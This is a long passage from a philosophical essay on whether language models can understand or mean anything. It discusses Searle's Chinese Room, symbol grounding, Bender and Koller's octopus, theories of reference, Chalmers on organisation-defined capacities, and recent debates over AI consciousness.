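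Segersven and Henttonen disagree, at least about how much passing the test requires. They argue that the objection associated with Searle and Block, that a system might pass by surface mimicry alone, understates how much competence fluent conversation takes. A person ordinarily passes as a member of a community only after living in it for a long time and picking up what its members know without saying. A model that passes among Finns has acquired something that serves a similar purpose. But Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Models seem to gain real but uneven competence from text.

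Training does matter when we ask whose understanding the answers express. Whoever wrote Searle's rulebook presumably knew Chinese, so one could credit the author with all the understanding and the room with none, as Block does with his programmers. A language model has no such author, and its engineers may not speak the language it is answering in. If a good answer expresses anybody's understanding, it must be that of the millions of people who wrote the training text, or the model's own. The credit belongs to the writers when the model repeats a passage from that text, but crediting them is much less convincing when it correctly answers a question to which nobody had written the answer. Even then, the model may depend on other people's work, as people do.

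### What an imagined case can establish

A definition has to hold in every possible case, so one imagined case can refute it. Block remarks that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. His lookup table is a similar counterexample to the idea that intelligence is just the capacity for sensible conversation, and it works because hardly anyone who hears how the table operates wants to call it intelligent. Searle's room has the same logical form, but it can't refute anything by itself because many people want to say that something in the room does understand.

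Intuition is also a poor guide to what a physical process can produce, as the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland tried to show in 1990 with a parody of Searle's argument. A man in a dark room waves a bar magnet about. Physicists say that light consists of electromagnetic waves and that a moving magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark, so the man concludes that the physicists are wrong. The magnet does produce waves, but they are far too weak and far too long for anyone to see. Searle replied that the comparison fails because formal symbols, unlike magnets, have no physical powers. A defender of strong AI would answer that a running computer has physical powers too, and that the program determines how they are organised. The disagreement is then about what computation is, and the story about the room doesn't help to settle it.

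Block was certain that the lookup table would not be intelligent. He was less sure about a computer that imitates a particular person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. He thought it would not be intelligent either, but admitted that this would take "some discussion". Intelligence becomes harder to rule out as a machine computes more of its output instead of looking it up, and a language model does a great deal of computation.

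## Whether text alone can give words meaning

Searle's broader argument rests on the premise that rules for handling symbols can never by themselves give the symbols meaning. Philosophers have theories of what makes a symbol be about something, and we can apply them to a machine that has learned from text. Most of these theories were first developed to explain how human words and thoughts get their meaning, and one that does this well deserves some trust when we apply it to a machine. But several that do fairly well with people lead to different conclusions about language models. The sentence "Paris is in France" is a convenient test, because any language model can produce it and nobody doubts what it means when a geography teacher says it.

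### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. She looks up one string of characters, finds more characters, and keeps looking them up without ever learning what any of them mean. He thought this would be difficult for a person who already speaks another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and he put programs that only manipulate symbols in that position. People can interpret a program's symbols, just as they can interpret the ink in a book, but in both cases the meaning comes from the readers' heads.

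Harnad starts from the premise that symbols cannot get their meaning solely from other symbols that have none. He uses perception to stop the regress. In his account, someone who sees a horse forms an inner copy of the shape it casts on her retina, which lets her judge how alike two horses look. To call it a horse and not a mule, she also needs a detector, probably learned from experience, for the features that separate horses from whatever she might confuse with them. The word "horse" names the things that set off this detector. She can then learn other words from descriptions, such as "zebra" from "a horse with stripes".

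Not every word needs its own link to perception. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats the dictionary as a network and examines how many words a reader must already know before she can learn the rest from definitions. If a dictionary defines "city" as a large town and "town" as a small city, a reader who knows neither word can't learn them from these definitions, but if she knows one she can learn the other. Similarly, many people use the word "Paris" without ever having been there. They can recognise towns and rivers, and other people have told them the rest. A model that has received only text can't recognise anything, so on Harnad's account the word "Paris" in its output has no meaning for the model, however many facts about the city it can list.

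Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules for manipulating discrete symbols. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and he suggested that they could detect horses. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a network trained only on text has much the same difficulty. Its vectors reflect which tokens occur together, and its only input is more tokens.

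### The octopus and the parrot

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument of this kind about language models in 2020. They imagine two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It knows the signal for "coconut" only by the signals that tend to come before and after it. The castaways may find the replies sensible, but intuitively the octopus isn't telling them anything about coconuts.

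Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and those intentions concern things outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment receives the signals but has no access to the intentions. They conclude that "a system exposed only to form in its training cannot in principle learn meaning", a passage Durt, Froese and Fuchs quote in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*.

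They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière remark, which counts against the prediction. But the argument in principle doesn't depend on it, because we can suppose that the octopus always answers well and still doubt that its signals are about coconuts.

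The argument's step from "only form" to "no meaning" is weaker, because the form of what people write depends partly on what they are writing about. In Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" the verbs follow the order of the events. "Paris" and "France" appear together in text partly because Paris is in France. Text therefore carries information about the world, and a good enough learner could extract some of it. A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that carrying information is not the same as meaning something, since smoke carries information about fire but isn't about fire in the way that the word "fire" is. That reply is correct, so anyone who thinks that models' words have meaning has to explain what those words have that smoke lacks.

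In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became a slogan for critics. They meant that a model stitches together pieces of language from its training text, according to how probably the pieces combine, without any reference to what they mean. The claim about meaning depends on the same premise as the octopus argument. The claim about stitching describes a mechanism, and researchers can test it. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) are among those who dispute it, questioning whether models only parrot the patterns in their training data. But if the octopus argument is sound, a model's words would mean nothing even if it did much more than stitch.

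### Cameras and robot bodies

The robot reply to the Chinese Room proposes giving the computer contact with the world, so that it has more than symbols to work with. Its supporters would put the computer in a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, so that it could learn the word for hamburger as a child does. Searle answered that the sensors would only supply more symbols; *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) gives his answer as "just more Chinese". Suppose a ticker tape in the room prints strings of digits from a video camera, and the man uses the rulebook to process them. He doesn't know where the digits come from, and they don't help him work out what any Chinese character means.

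The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A man reading digits off a tape may be the wrong kind of link between hamburgers and the word for them, but that doesn't mean every kind is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Searle's answer also relies on what the man in the room doesn't know, so the virtual mind reply applies to it too. Searle could still defend his answer, because he thought meaning was subjective and went with consciousness, which no camera would supply. But someone who doesn't already share this view of meaning has little reason to accept his answer.

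Engineers now build machines of roughly this kind. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "large language model" broadly, to include systems that process images, code and commands to tools, and it also covers models that combine vision, language and action. "Text alone" therefore no longer accurately describes many current systems.

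A model trained on pictures with captions learns to give a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and the word "Paris" nearby vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this ties one representation to another without explaining how either comes to be about anything in the world. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict each short stretch of the recordings from what came before. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch, the sound of a ball and the movements of kicking, but it would never have kicked anything. Like a text model, it would have only records of other people's interactions with the world. They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer, though they grant that such recordings would hold far more information about the world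 than text does.

This is convincing about recordings but less so about a robot that learns by acting, because such a robot makes its own mistakes and can learn from their consequences. If it misapplies the word "cup", its hand closes on nothing. Harnad asked for the ability to pick out the things that words name, and a robot that reliably fetches the cup has a fair amount of that ability. Like most people, it would still have to learn about Paris mostly from what others have written.

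### Meaning as a role among other states

According to conceptual role theories, a word or an inner state gets its meaning from its relations to other words or states, such as the inferences it supports. Someone who accepts "Paris is in France" should also accept that a person in Paris is in Europe, and should reject "Paris is in Spain". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning through such relations. They added that we have to examine how a model's inner states relate to one another to settle the matter, because looking at its training data or the task of predicting the next word isn't enough. If they are right, the octopus story leaves out what matters most, since it describes what the octopus received but very little of what the octopus did with it.

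The theory works very well for a word like "and". Anyone who knows that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that A and B each follow from it, knows what "and" means. It works less well for the name of a city. Suppose a text contains only these two sentences:

- Paris is in France.
- Berlin is in Germany.

Now swap the names, so that "Paris" refers to Berlin, "France" to Germany, and the other way round. Both sentences are still true, and each still supports the same inferences, so nothing in the relations between the words shows which city is which. More text helps, because if Paris is also on the Seine then "Seine" has to refer to the river in Berlin. But the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that matching a structure is too easy. Take any relation *R* among *n* words, choose any *n* objects you like, such as pebbles, and pair each word *a* with a pebble *f*(*a*). Then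 define a relation *S* among the pebbles:

*S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds exactly when *R*(*a*, *b*) holds.

The pebbles under *S* have exactly the same structure as the words under *R*. If shared structure were enough for reference, the words would refer to the pebbles just as much as they refer to cities.

A conceptual role theorist can rule out *S* as a trick and count only relations that matter independently of the words, such as distance or containment. This requirement is much stricter, and Coelho Mollo and Millière cite experiments in which researchers predicted the coordinates of cities from text models' inner states with better than chance accuracy. But this adds something about the world to a theory that was supposed to need only relations among inner states. The title of Piantadosi and Hill's paper, *Meaning without reference in large language models*, suggests another response,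 that meaning doesn't require reference. On that view, the model's "Paris is in France" can have much of its ordinary meaning even if nothing connects it to the actual city.

### Reference through other people

Externalists hold that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that had always been in a vat, wired to a computer that generated a virtual world. He argued that the brain couldn't wonder whether it was in a vat, because it had no contact with real vats and so its word "vat" didn't refer to them. The same reasoning suggests that the words of a model that has only received text may not refer to real things either.

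However, externalists also hold that speakers can borrow reference from one another. As Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, most people have never been near enriched uranium. They can still talk about it because their use of the word goes back through other speakers to people who have handled it. A farmer who has never left Ohio can refer to Paris in the same way.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue on these grounds that language models can refer. The word "Paris" in the training text came from people who were talking about Paris, and the model's use of it continues that history. This history is easy to miss in the dictionary and octopus examples, which encourage us to think of text as bare shapes. Putnam's ant leaves a trail in the sand that looks like a drawing of Winston Churchill, but the trail doesn't depict him, because the resemblance is an accident. By contrast, a model would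 not produce "Paris is in France" if people had not used those names for that city and that country. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also defend an externalist approach to AI. They propose taking philosophers' theories about human speakers, removing whatever is peculiar to humans, and applying the rest to AI.

It is hard to decide which conditions for reference can be dropped. A causal link to people who were talking about Paris isn't enough, because a photocopied "Paris" has that link and nobody thinks the photocopier refers to anything. On the account of names associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as the people she got it from did. If that takes a genuine intention, a model needs something like a mind before its words can refer, and externalism doesn't settle whether it has one. If it is enough to keep using the name in new sentences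 in line with everyone else's use, language models probably qualify and photocopiers don't. We seem to require only this much of a small child, who can talk about Paris without any views about how other people use the word.

Even on the weaker requirement, externalism supports only the claim that the name refers, not that the model has asserted anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) notes that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to think of a speaker with intentions. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) goes further and argues that a model's tokens have no meaning on their own, but acquire it when people interpret them, judge them correct or incorrect, and take responsibility for the consequences. One might object that a letter means something before anybody opens it, though Fenoglio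 could reply that its writer was already taking part in these practices.

### Meaning as a function

Another group of theories appeals to history to explain how a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. On these theories, an inner state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, natural selection favoured certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a cell that fires when no edge is present misrepresents the scene.

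Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can satisfy both conditions without cameras or bodies. The information reaches a model through text written by people who have interacted with the world. Functions are harder to establish, because the immediate standard in pretraining is whether the predicted token matches the next one in the text. If a writer mistakenly put Paris in Belgium, a model that predicts "Belgium" at that point meets that standard. But when people later rate a model's answers, they judge them partly on whether they are true. Training then favours "Paris is in France" over "Paris is in Belgium" because of where Paris is, so a model that gives a false answer fails to perform a function it acquired in training. They think worked examples in a prompt can sometimes set a similar standard, but only while the prompt lasts.

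One might object that raters reward what they believe, which isn't always true. If every rater thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour that answer, so perhaps the model's function is only to agree with its raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a state can have the function of representing something and still be wrong much of the time, like a prey animal's frequent false alarms about predators. But evolution favoured the alarms because of real predators, whereas the ratings follow the facts only where the raters know them. The argument therefore looks fairly good for Paris and France, where raters do know the facts, but worse for subjects on which they are often wrong. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the connection between representations and things in the world is what matters here, but argues that the problem remains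 unsolved.

### How much of meaning is in text

Durt and colleagues agree with Bender and Koller that people use language in the real world and that how they use it has a great deal to do with meaning. But they think this use leaves patterns in what people write, so a model of those patterns captures part of what the words mean. People use "Paris is in France" in geography lessons, when booking flights, and to make clear that they don't mean the Paris in Texas. Text records some of this but omits the map on the classroom wall and the speaker's tone of voice. Readers fill in missing context when they interpret a text, which makes it easier for a model to produce something that seems meaningful. Durt and colleagues therefore attribute the models' success to how patterned human language is, and they don't credit the models with understanding.

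Other researchers give reasons to think the missing part is large. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reject the assumption that a language is a distinct and complete thing that a model could capture. Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues, in *No usage-based linguistics without language use*, grant that models are excellent at finding patterns but say the models lack interaction, a crucial part of using a language.

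It seems hard to deny that text carries part of meaning, but this could mean two things. It could mean that text holds only some of the information about how people use a word. It could also mean that a model's word is only partly about its object, which is a much stranger claim. The first doesn't imply the second, since a street map with half the streets missing is still a map of Paris. Durt and colleagues make a good case for the first claim, but it doesn't settle whether the model's "Paris" refers to the city.

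The table gives the answer that each theory implies for "Paris is in France" when a model trained only on text produces it.

| Theory | What it takes for "Paris" to mean Paris | Text-only model | Would cameras or a body help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's view | A mind with causal powers like a brain's | No | No |
| Sensory grounding | Links to things the system can recognise | No | Yes |
| Communicative intent | An intention to communicate about something outside language | No | Only if the system could also form intentions |
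| Conceptual role | The right relations to other inner states | Largely, if it has those relations | Somewhat, by adding relations |
| Externalism | A history of use that leads back to the city | Probably | Not needed |
| Function | Information about the city, and the function of carrying it | Probably, after training that rewards truth | Not needed, and not enough alone |
| Patterns of use | The word's place in people's dealings with one another and the world | In part | Somewhat, by adding what writing omits |

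The geography teacher meets every requirement in the table. She has seen towns, she means to inform her pupils, she can draw the inferences, she got the name from other speakers, and people have corrected her when she was wrong. These things normally go together in people, so it is hard to tell from human cases which of them matter. A language model has only some of them, so whether its words have meaning can depend on which theory is correct, even though the teacher's words have meaning under all of the theories.

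### From meaning to understanding

Even if the externalists are right and a model's "Paris" refers to Paris, very little follows about whether the model understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and think grounded inner states would probably not be enough for understanding. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, although his word "elm" referred to elms. To understand even a little geography, a model would also have to connect facts, for example by working out that someone arrested in Paris will face a French court, or that moving the government to Lyon wouldn't move the city.

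Meaning and understanding are more closely related on a conceptual role theory, because the inferences that give a sentence its meaning are also inferences that someone who understands it can draw. But they still differ, since a speaker may know enough to use the word "gravity" properly but not nearly enough to understand gravity.

It is also unclear whether understanding always requires words that refer to things in the world. Understanding geography presumably does, since a system whose words did not refer to any place could hardly understand where places are. Arithmetic may be different, because much of it concerns relations, and a system can find examples of numbers in whatever it receives. The octopus, for example, can count the signals in the cable even though it has never encountered a coconut. Someone who denies that it understands anything about coconuts could therefore still accept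 that it might understand why there is no largest prime.

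## The difference between simulating a capacity and having it

A student who can explain why there is no largest prime, and can adapt the proof to a related problem, understands something about numbers. When a computer gives the same explanation, a sceptic can say that it only simulates understanding. Searle argued in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so there is no reason to think that a simulation of understanding would understand anything.

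The idea is older than Searle's paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even the most perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

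Later writers added other examples. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a paper about sentience, gives the example of a simulated kidney that filters no blood. Nobody disputes the examples of the kidney or the storm. But Douglas Hofstadter, Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland were among those who replied that whether a simulation has the real capacity depends on what is being simulated. If a phone simulates an old mechanical calculator and displays 12 for 5 + 7, the phone really has added 5 and 7.

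### Organisation and material

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), David Chalmers offers a way to tell the two kinds of case apart. He asks whether a capacity would survive every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. Such changes include stretching the system, moving it, replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one, and swapping a small part for another that does the same job.

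A system can lose some capacities even when its parts keep interacting in the same pattern. A plane on the ground can keep the pattern it had in the air, but it isn't flying. If someone gradually replaced everything involved in digestion with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, at some point no food would break down. Capacities like these are material-defined, because they depend on particular substances, surroundings or physical effects. A capacity that survives every change that preserves the pattern is organisation-defined, and a computer that reproduces the right pattern has that capacity. The computer must reproduce the pattern and not just the outputs, since Chalmers accepts that a machine like Block's lookup table might behave like a person and have no mind.

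Adding is organisation-defined, meaning that anything whose states change in the right pattern adds, whether it is made of gears or transistors. Playing chess is also organisation-defined, at least in the sense of choosing legal moves that tend to win, because the rules don't require the pieces or players to be made of any particular material. If real playing involves wanting to win, then a chess program only simulates a player, but it still produces real checkmates. Proving is an even clearer case. If a program that simulates a mathematician prints a valid proof, mathematicians can check it and rely on the theorem.

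These examples don't yet show that a computer could understand anything. Searle said his adding machine "understands nothing", and he was surely right, although it adds perfectly well. Understanding addition would take more, such as seeing why carrying the one works. But Kvanvig, Grimm and Hills describe that extra part as grasping connections and being able to use them, and their accounts don't mention any particular material. On those accounts, understanding seems to be defined by organisation.

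Chalmers takes the same view of learning and belief, following the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who defined such states by their causal roles. He makes an exception for anything that depends on a person's surroundings. If someone knows that the shop is open and we move her to a town where the shop is shut, she no longer knows it, even if nothing changes in her head. Understanding Paris might also require a connection with Paris that inner organisation can't provide.

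Feeling is harder to classify. Pain usually makes people cry out and avoid things, but it also hurts, and the hurting doesn't seem to be a matter of what pain does. Chalmers agrees that we probably can't define experiences by what they do, but he argues separately that they too depend only on how a system is organised.

Searle rejects this classification of understanding, and the test alone can't show that he is wrong. But it shows that the storm comparison adds little to his case. The comparison works only if understanding is more like rain than like adding, and his main reason for thinking so is the Chinese Room. Someone who doubts that argument can accept everything he says about storms without accepting his conclusion about understanding.

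### The brain simulator reply

Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that simulates, in order, every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she listens to a story and answers questions about it. They argued that if she understands the story, we can hardly deny that the program does too.

Searle thought this was an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to propose, because much of the appeal of strong AI was that we could learn how the mind works without studying the brain. In reply, he imagined a man operating a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English program which valves to open and close, and a Chinese answer comes out of the pipes. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the two together don't either, since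 the man could in principle do the whole thing in his imagination and still not understand Chinese. The pipes reproduce the formal structure of the neuron firings, but he thought they lack the causal properties that let a brain produce understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this story has a different basis from the Chinese Room. Searle could report that he didn't understand Chinese in the Chinese Room, but the man in this story just opens valves, so we have to rely on a feeling that plumbing couldn't understand anything. That feeling may be right, but it is much the same as the one behind Leibniz's mill example.

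Searle also argued, more directly, that a formal model's only causal power is to produce its own next stage when it runs. This is a serious limitation if understanding is material-defined, because a brain does much more than that. But if understanding is organisation-defined, the only power a system needs is to produce the right next stage in the right way.

Searle also worried that if running the right program were enough for a mind, far too many things would have one. At some level of description a stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. Chalmers has a good answer. A stomach does carry out some computation, as everything does, but strong AI claims only that certain computations are enough for a mind, and its supporters have no reason to think that stomachs perform any of those.

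### The Chinese Nation

In 1978 Block imagined the population of China doing the work of neurons. Each citizen gets a list of telephone numbers, and whenever her phone rings she calls everyone on the list. Nobody has to say anything, because only the pattern of calls matters. If the calls reproduce the pattern of activity in the brain of somebody in pain, functionalism implies that the nation is in pain, even if every citizen feels fine, and many people find this absurd.

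Block was mainly interested in experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that his example applies to any mental state, including understanding a language, but the example is less persuasive for understanding. If the calls matched the activity of an engineer's brain and we decoded the result as a sound design for a bridge, the nation would have solved a problem that perhaps none of its citizens could solve. It seems far less strange to say that the nation understands something about bridges than that it has a headache. So we could accept Block's example as an objection to functionalism about pain and still be functionalists about understanding.

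### Replacing neurons one at a time

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied to Searle in 1980 with a thought experiment about meaning. Surgeons replace the cells of your brain with chips, a few at a time, and each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, you would keep talking just as before "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

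The Stanford Encyclopedia connects this to the Chinese Room. In its scenario, a disease destroys Otto's neurons, and surgeons fit an artificial one beside each neuron that fails. Unknown to Otto, Searle operates the artificial neurons by radio from his room, following a program. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more of the brain. Otto goes on talking and reasoning as before, and it is hard to say when he would stop understanding his own words.

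The lack of a clear moment when Otto stops understanding doesn't prove much, since a man can go bald without any particular hair making the difference. But a balding man visibly has less hair, whereas Otto can still explain, infer and correct himself as well as ever, through the same pattern of inner steps. If he has lost his understanding, understanding makes no difference to anything he can do. Searle could accept this, but understanding would then be separate from the abilities that are normally our reason for caring about it.

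Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue about experience. His argument, which he gave in full in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), assumes for the sake of contradiction that two systems could have the same organisation and different experiences because one consists of neurons and the other of silicon. It then goes like this:

1. Engineers can turn one system into the other in small steps, so some pair of systems along the way must differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences.
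2. Suppose one of that pair sees bright red where the other sees bright blue. Take the first, install a silicon copy beside the neural circuit in which they differ, and add a switch between the two circuits.
3. Flipping the switch changes the experience from red to blue. But the organisation stays the same, so the person can't react to the change or even form the thought that something strange has happened.
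4. Chalmers finds it absurd that experiences could dance back and forth like this without the person being able to notice, so he rejects the assumption.

The fourth step is the weak point. Chalmers thinks we should define noticing by its effects, but someone who thinks experience can change while function stays the same might accept that the person wouldn't notice. This objection concerns experience, so it doesn't support the view that Otto stops understanding.

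In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026) objects that a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical signals leaves a lot out, because a living neuron is also part of the body's chemical and hormonal system. He compares the chip to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a natural heart does, so patients with one often suffer subtle deficits. This is a fair warning about copying too little. But if a hormone changes how neurons fire, a chip that ignores it doesn't do the same job, so the thought experiment already excludes that chip. A chemical process that affects nothing the person says or thinks might conceivably matter to what she feels, but it is difficult to see why her grasp of engineering would depend on it.

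Even if Chalmers and Pylyshyn are right, their replacement argument applies only to machines organised like a human brain. Nobody designs a language model to copy the brain's pattern of causes, so the argument shows at most that silicon is no obstacle to understanding. It leaves open whether a language model's own organisation is suitable for understanding.

### Whether computation is in the eye of the observer

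All of these replies assume that a machine's organisation is a fact about the machine. In 1988 Putnam argued that on the usual definition almost any object carries out almost any computation, and in 1990 Searle wrote that his wall could count as running WordStar, a word processor of the time. Searle developed the point in a 1992 book, which, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, held that a computer processes information only because people, who have minds, can interpret what it does. But whether something has a mind can't depend on an interpreter. Searle had already complained in 1980 that if it did, anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as mental. If minds exist independently of observers and computations don't, having a mind can't consist in computing.

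The trick is easy to do with a rock. Suppose a lamp has a button and two states, off and on. Pressing the button changes the state, which otherwise stays the same. The rock is warming in the morning sun, and tapping it with a finger counts as a press. An observer records the rock's temperature at the start of each minute and whether anyone tapped it, and afterwards he labels the temperatures.

| Minute | Temperature and its label | Tap? | What the lamp would do | Next temperature and its label |
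|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 °C, "off" | Yes | Turn on | 15.2 °C, "on" |
| 2 | 15.2 °C, "on" | No | Stay on | 15.3 °C, "on" |
| 3 | 15.3 °C, "on" | Yes | Turn off | 15.5 °C, "off" |
| 4 | 15.5 °C, "off" | Yes | Turn on | 15.6 °C, "on" |

The rock was bound to get all four steps right, because its temperature never repeats and the observer can give each new temperature whatever label he needs. With a longer record, he could do the same for a much more complicated machine. If this is enough to carry out a computation, then, as the philosopher Frances Egan explains, computational explanations of the mind are trivial.

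Chalmers replies that a system carries out a computation only if it *would* make the right transition from each of its states for each possible input, including inputs it never received. If nobody had tapped the rock in minute 1, the lamp would have stayed off. The rock would still have warmed to 15.2 °C, because a finger tap hardly affects its temperature, and the label for 15.2 °C is "on". So the rock doesn't work as a lamp switch, and the labels only describe what happened to it that morning.

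This requirement becomes very demanding for larger machines. The lamp has four transition rules, one for each combination of state and input, and each rule requires one of two results. If the results were random, they would all be right with a probability of (½)⁴, or one in sixteen, so it isn't surprising that lots of simple objects carry out simple computations. Chalmers then considers a computation whose state has 1,000 components with ten possible values each. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and for each of them there is at least one rule that selects one result out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states satisfies every rule is less than one in

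(10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰) = 10^(10¹⁰⁰³)

Chalmers admits that one object can carry out several computations at once, and that Putnam's argument could be repaired to work for very simple machines that take no input. He concludes that such machines have too little structure to be useful for describing minds. Even with these concessions, the wall doesn't run WordStar, however anyone interprets it.

The computer scientist Mark Bishop objected that transitions that never happen can't affect experience. If engineers knew a robot's inputs for the next minute and deleted its instructions for every other input, exactly the same events would occur inside it during that minute, so it would be strange if the deletion changed what the robot felt. Bishop concluded that a computational theory of experience can't appeal to unused transitions, and so would have to grant experience to rocks as well.

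That is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks computation is enough for feeling. It doesn't apply to understanding, because understanding includes the ability to handle new cases, so when we ask whether a system understands, we are asking partly about the transitions that didn't occur.

### Recent versions of the argument

Lerchner's paper, from March 2026, combines the storm example with the point about the observer. He works at Google DeepMind but doesn't present the view as his employer's, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). He writes that a graphics processor simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. He defines simulation as manipulating symbols to track the relations between concepts, and instantiation as reproducing the physical dynamics of a process. In his view, symbols exist only once a conscious being, whom he calls a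 mapmaker, decides that certain physical states count as certain symbols. He argues that because computation first requires a conscious being, it can't produce consciousness.

One of Lerchner's examples is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret them, the voltages represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. This shows that the voltages alone don't determine what they stand for. But Chalmers deliberately leaves meaning out of his definition of computation, which requires only physical states that lead reliably to one another. Lerchner agrees that a transistor can settle into stable states without anyone's help.

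*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against this kind of reply. It argues that grouping different physical systems as the same type of mechanism is still abstraction, which needs a mapmaker to say which systems belong to the group. But roundness is also an abstract property that very different things share, and planets were round before anybody classified them.

Lerchner presents his argument as one about consciousness, but part of it would also count against machine understanding. He holds that a real concept, such as red, must come from experience, so a machine that feels nothing has only clusters of data. This is plausible for red but much less so for prime numbers, which don't look or feel like anything. He also concedes that neural networks can model complex relations and that a robot's symbols can refer to things around it. Someone who thinks understanding means grasping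 how things are related could conclude from these concessions that a machine without experience might still understand a good deal.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, a reply from June 2026, reasonably asks critics to name what a simulation with the right causal organisation would lack, and to explain why consciousness needs it. But the paper doesn't claim to show that consciousness is computational, or that ordinary computers have the right organisation for it.

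The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (The Atlantic, June 2026) that a chatbot is a fictional character. Nobody thinks a language model brings Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan back to life when it writes a conversation between them. Chiang sees no important difference when the characters are a user and a helpful chatbot, and a person types the user's lines. He also thinks that emotions need a body. In a passage quoted in *bodies. they're gonna need bodies* (botwerks, 2026), he says that desperation is inseparable from a flood of stress hormones such as cortisol. By Chalmers's test, he takes emotion to be material-defined, like digestion.

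80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* objects that describing a model's calculations in unimpressive terms can't show that it isn't conscious, since we could describe a brain's workings the same way. Chiang's comparison with fiction doesn't depend only on such descriptions, and it is a good reason not to believe a chatbot that says it is lonely. But it tells us little about understanding. Unlike a fictional Caesar's conquests, a fictional mathematician's valid proof of a new theorem is real. In a novel, we would assume the author had worked it out. When a language model writes the dialogue, pointing out that the mathematician is fictional doesn't settle who or what did.

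## Reasons, commitment and caring as conditions of sapience

If someone finds a gap in a mathematician's proof, she has to fill the gap or stop claiming the theorem. Some philosophers think that answering for one's claims in this way is part of what thinking is. If they are right, the visitor to Leibniz's mill missed this aspect of thinking because it isn't among the machine's parts. Others think that a real thinker must also care about something. On either view, a machine could produce a valid proof, and even go through the right inner steps, without being sapient.

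### The parrot and the child

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wrote in 1956 that when we call a state knowledge, we not only describe it but place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. A thermometer may be perfectly reliable, but it can't justify its reading when someone objects that it is hanging in the sun.

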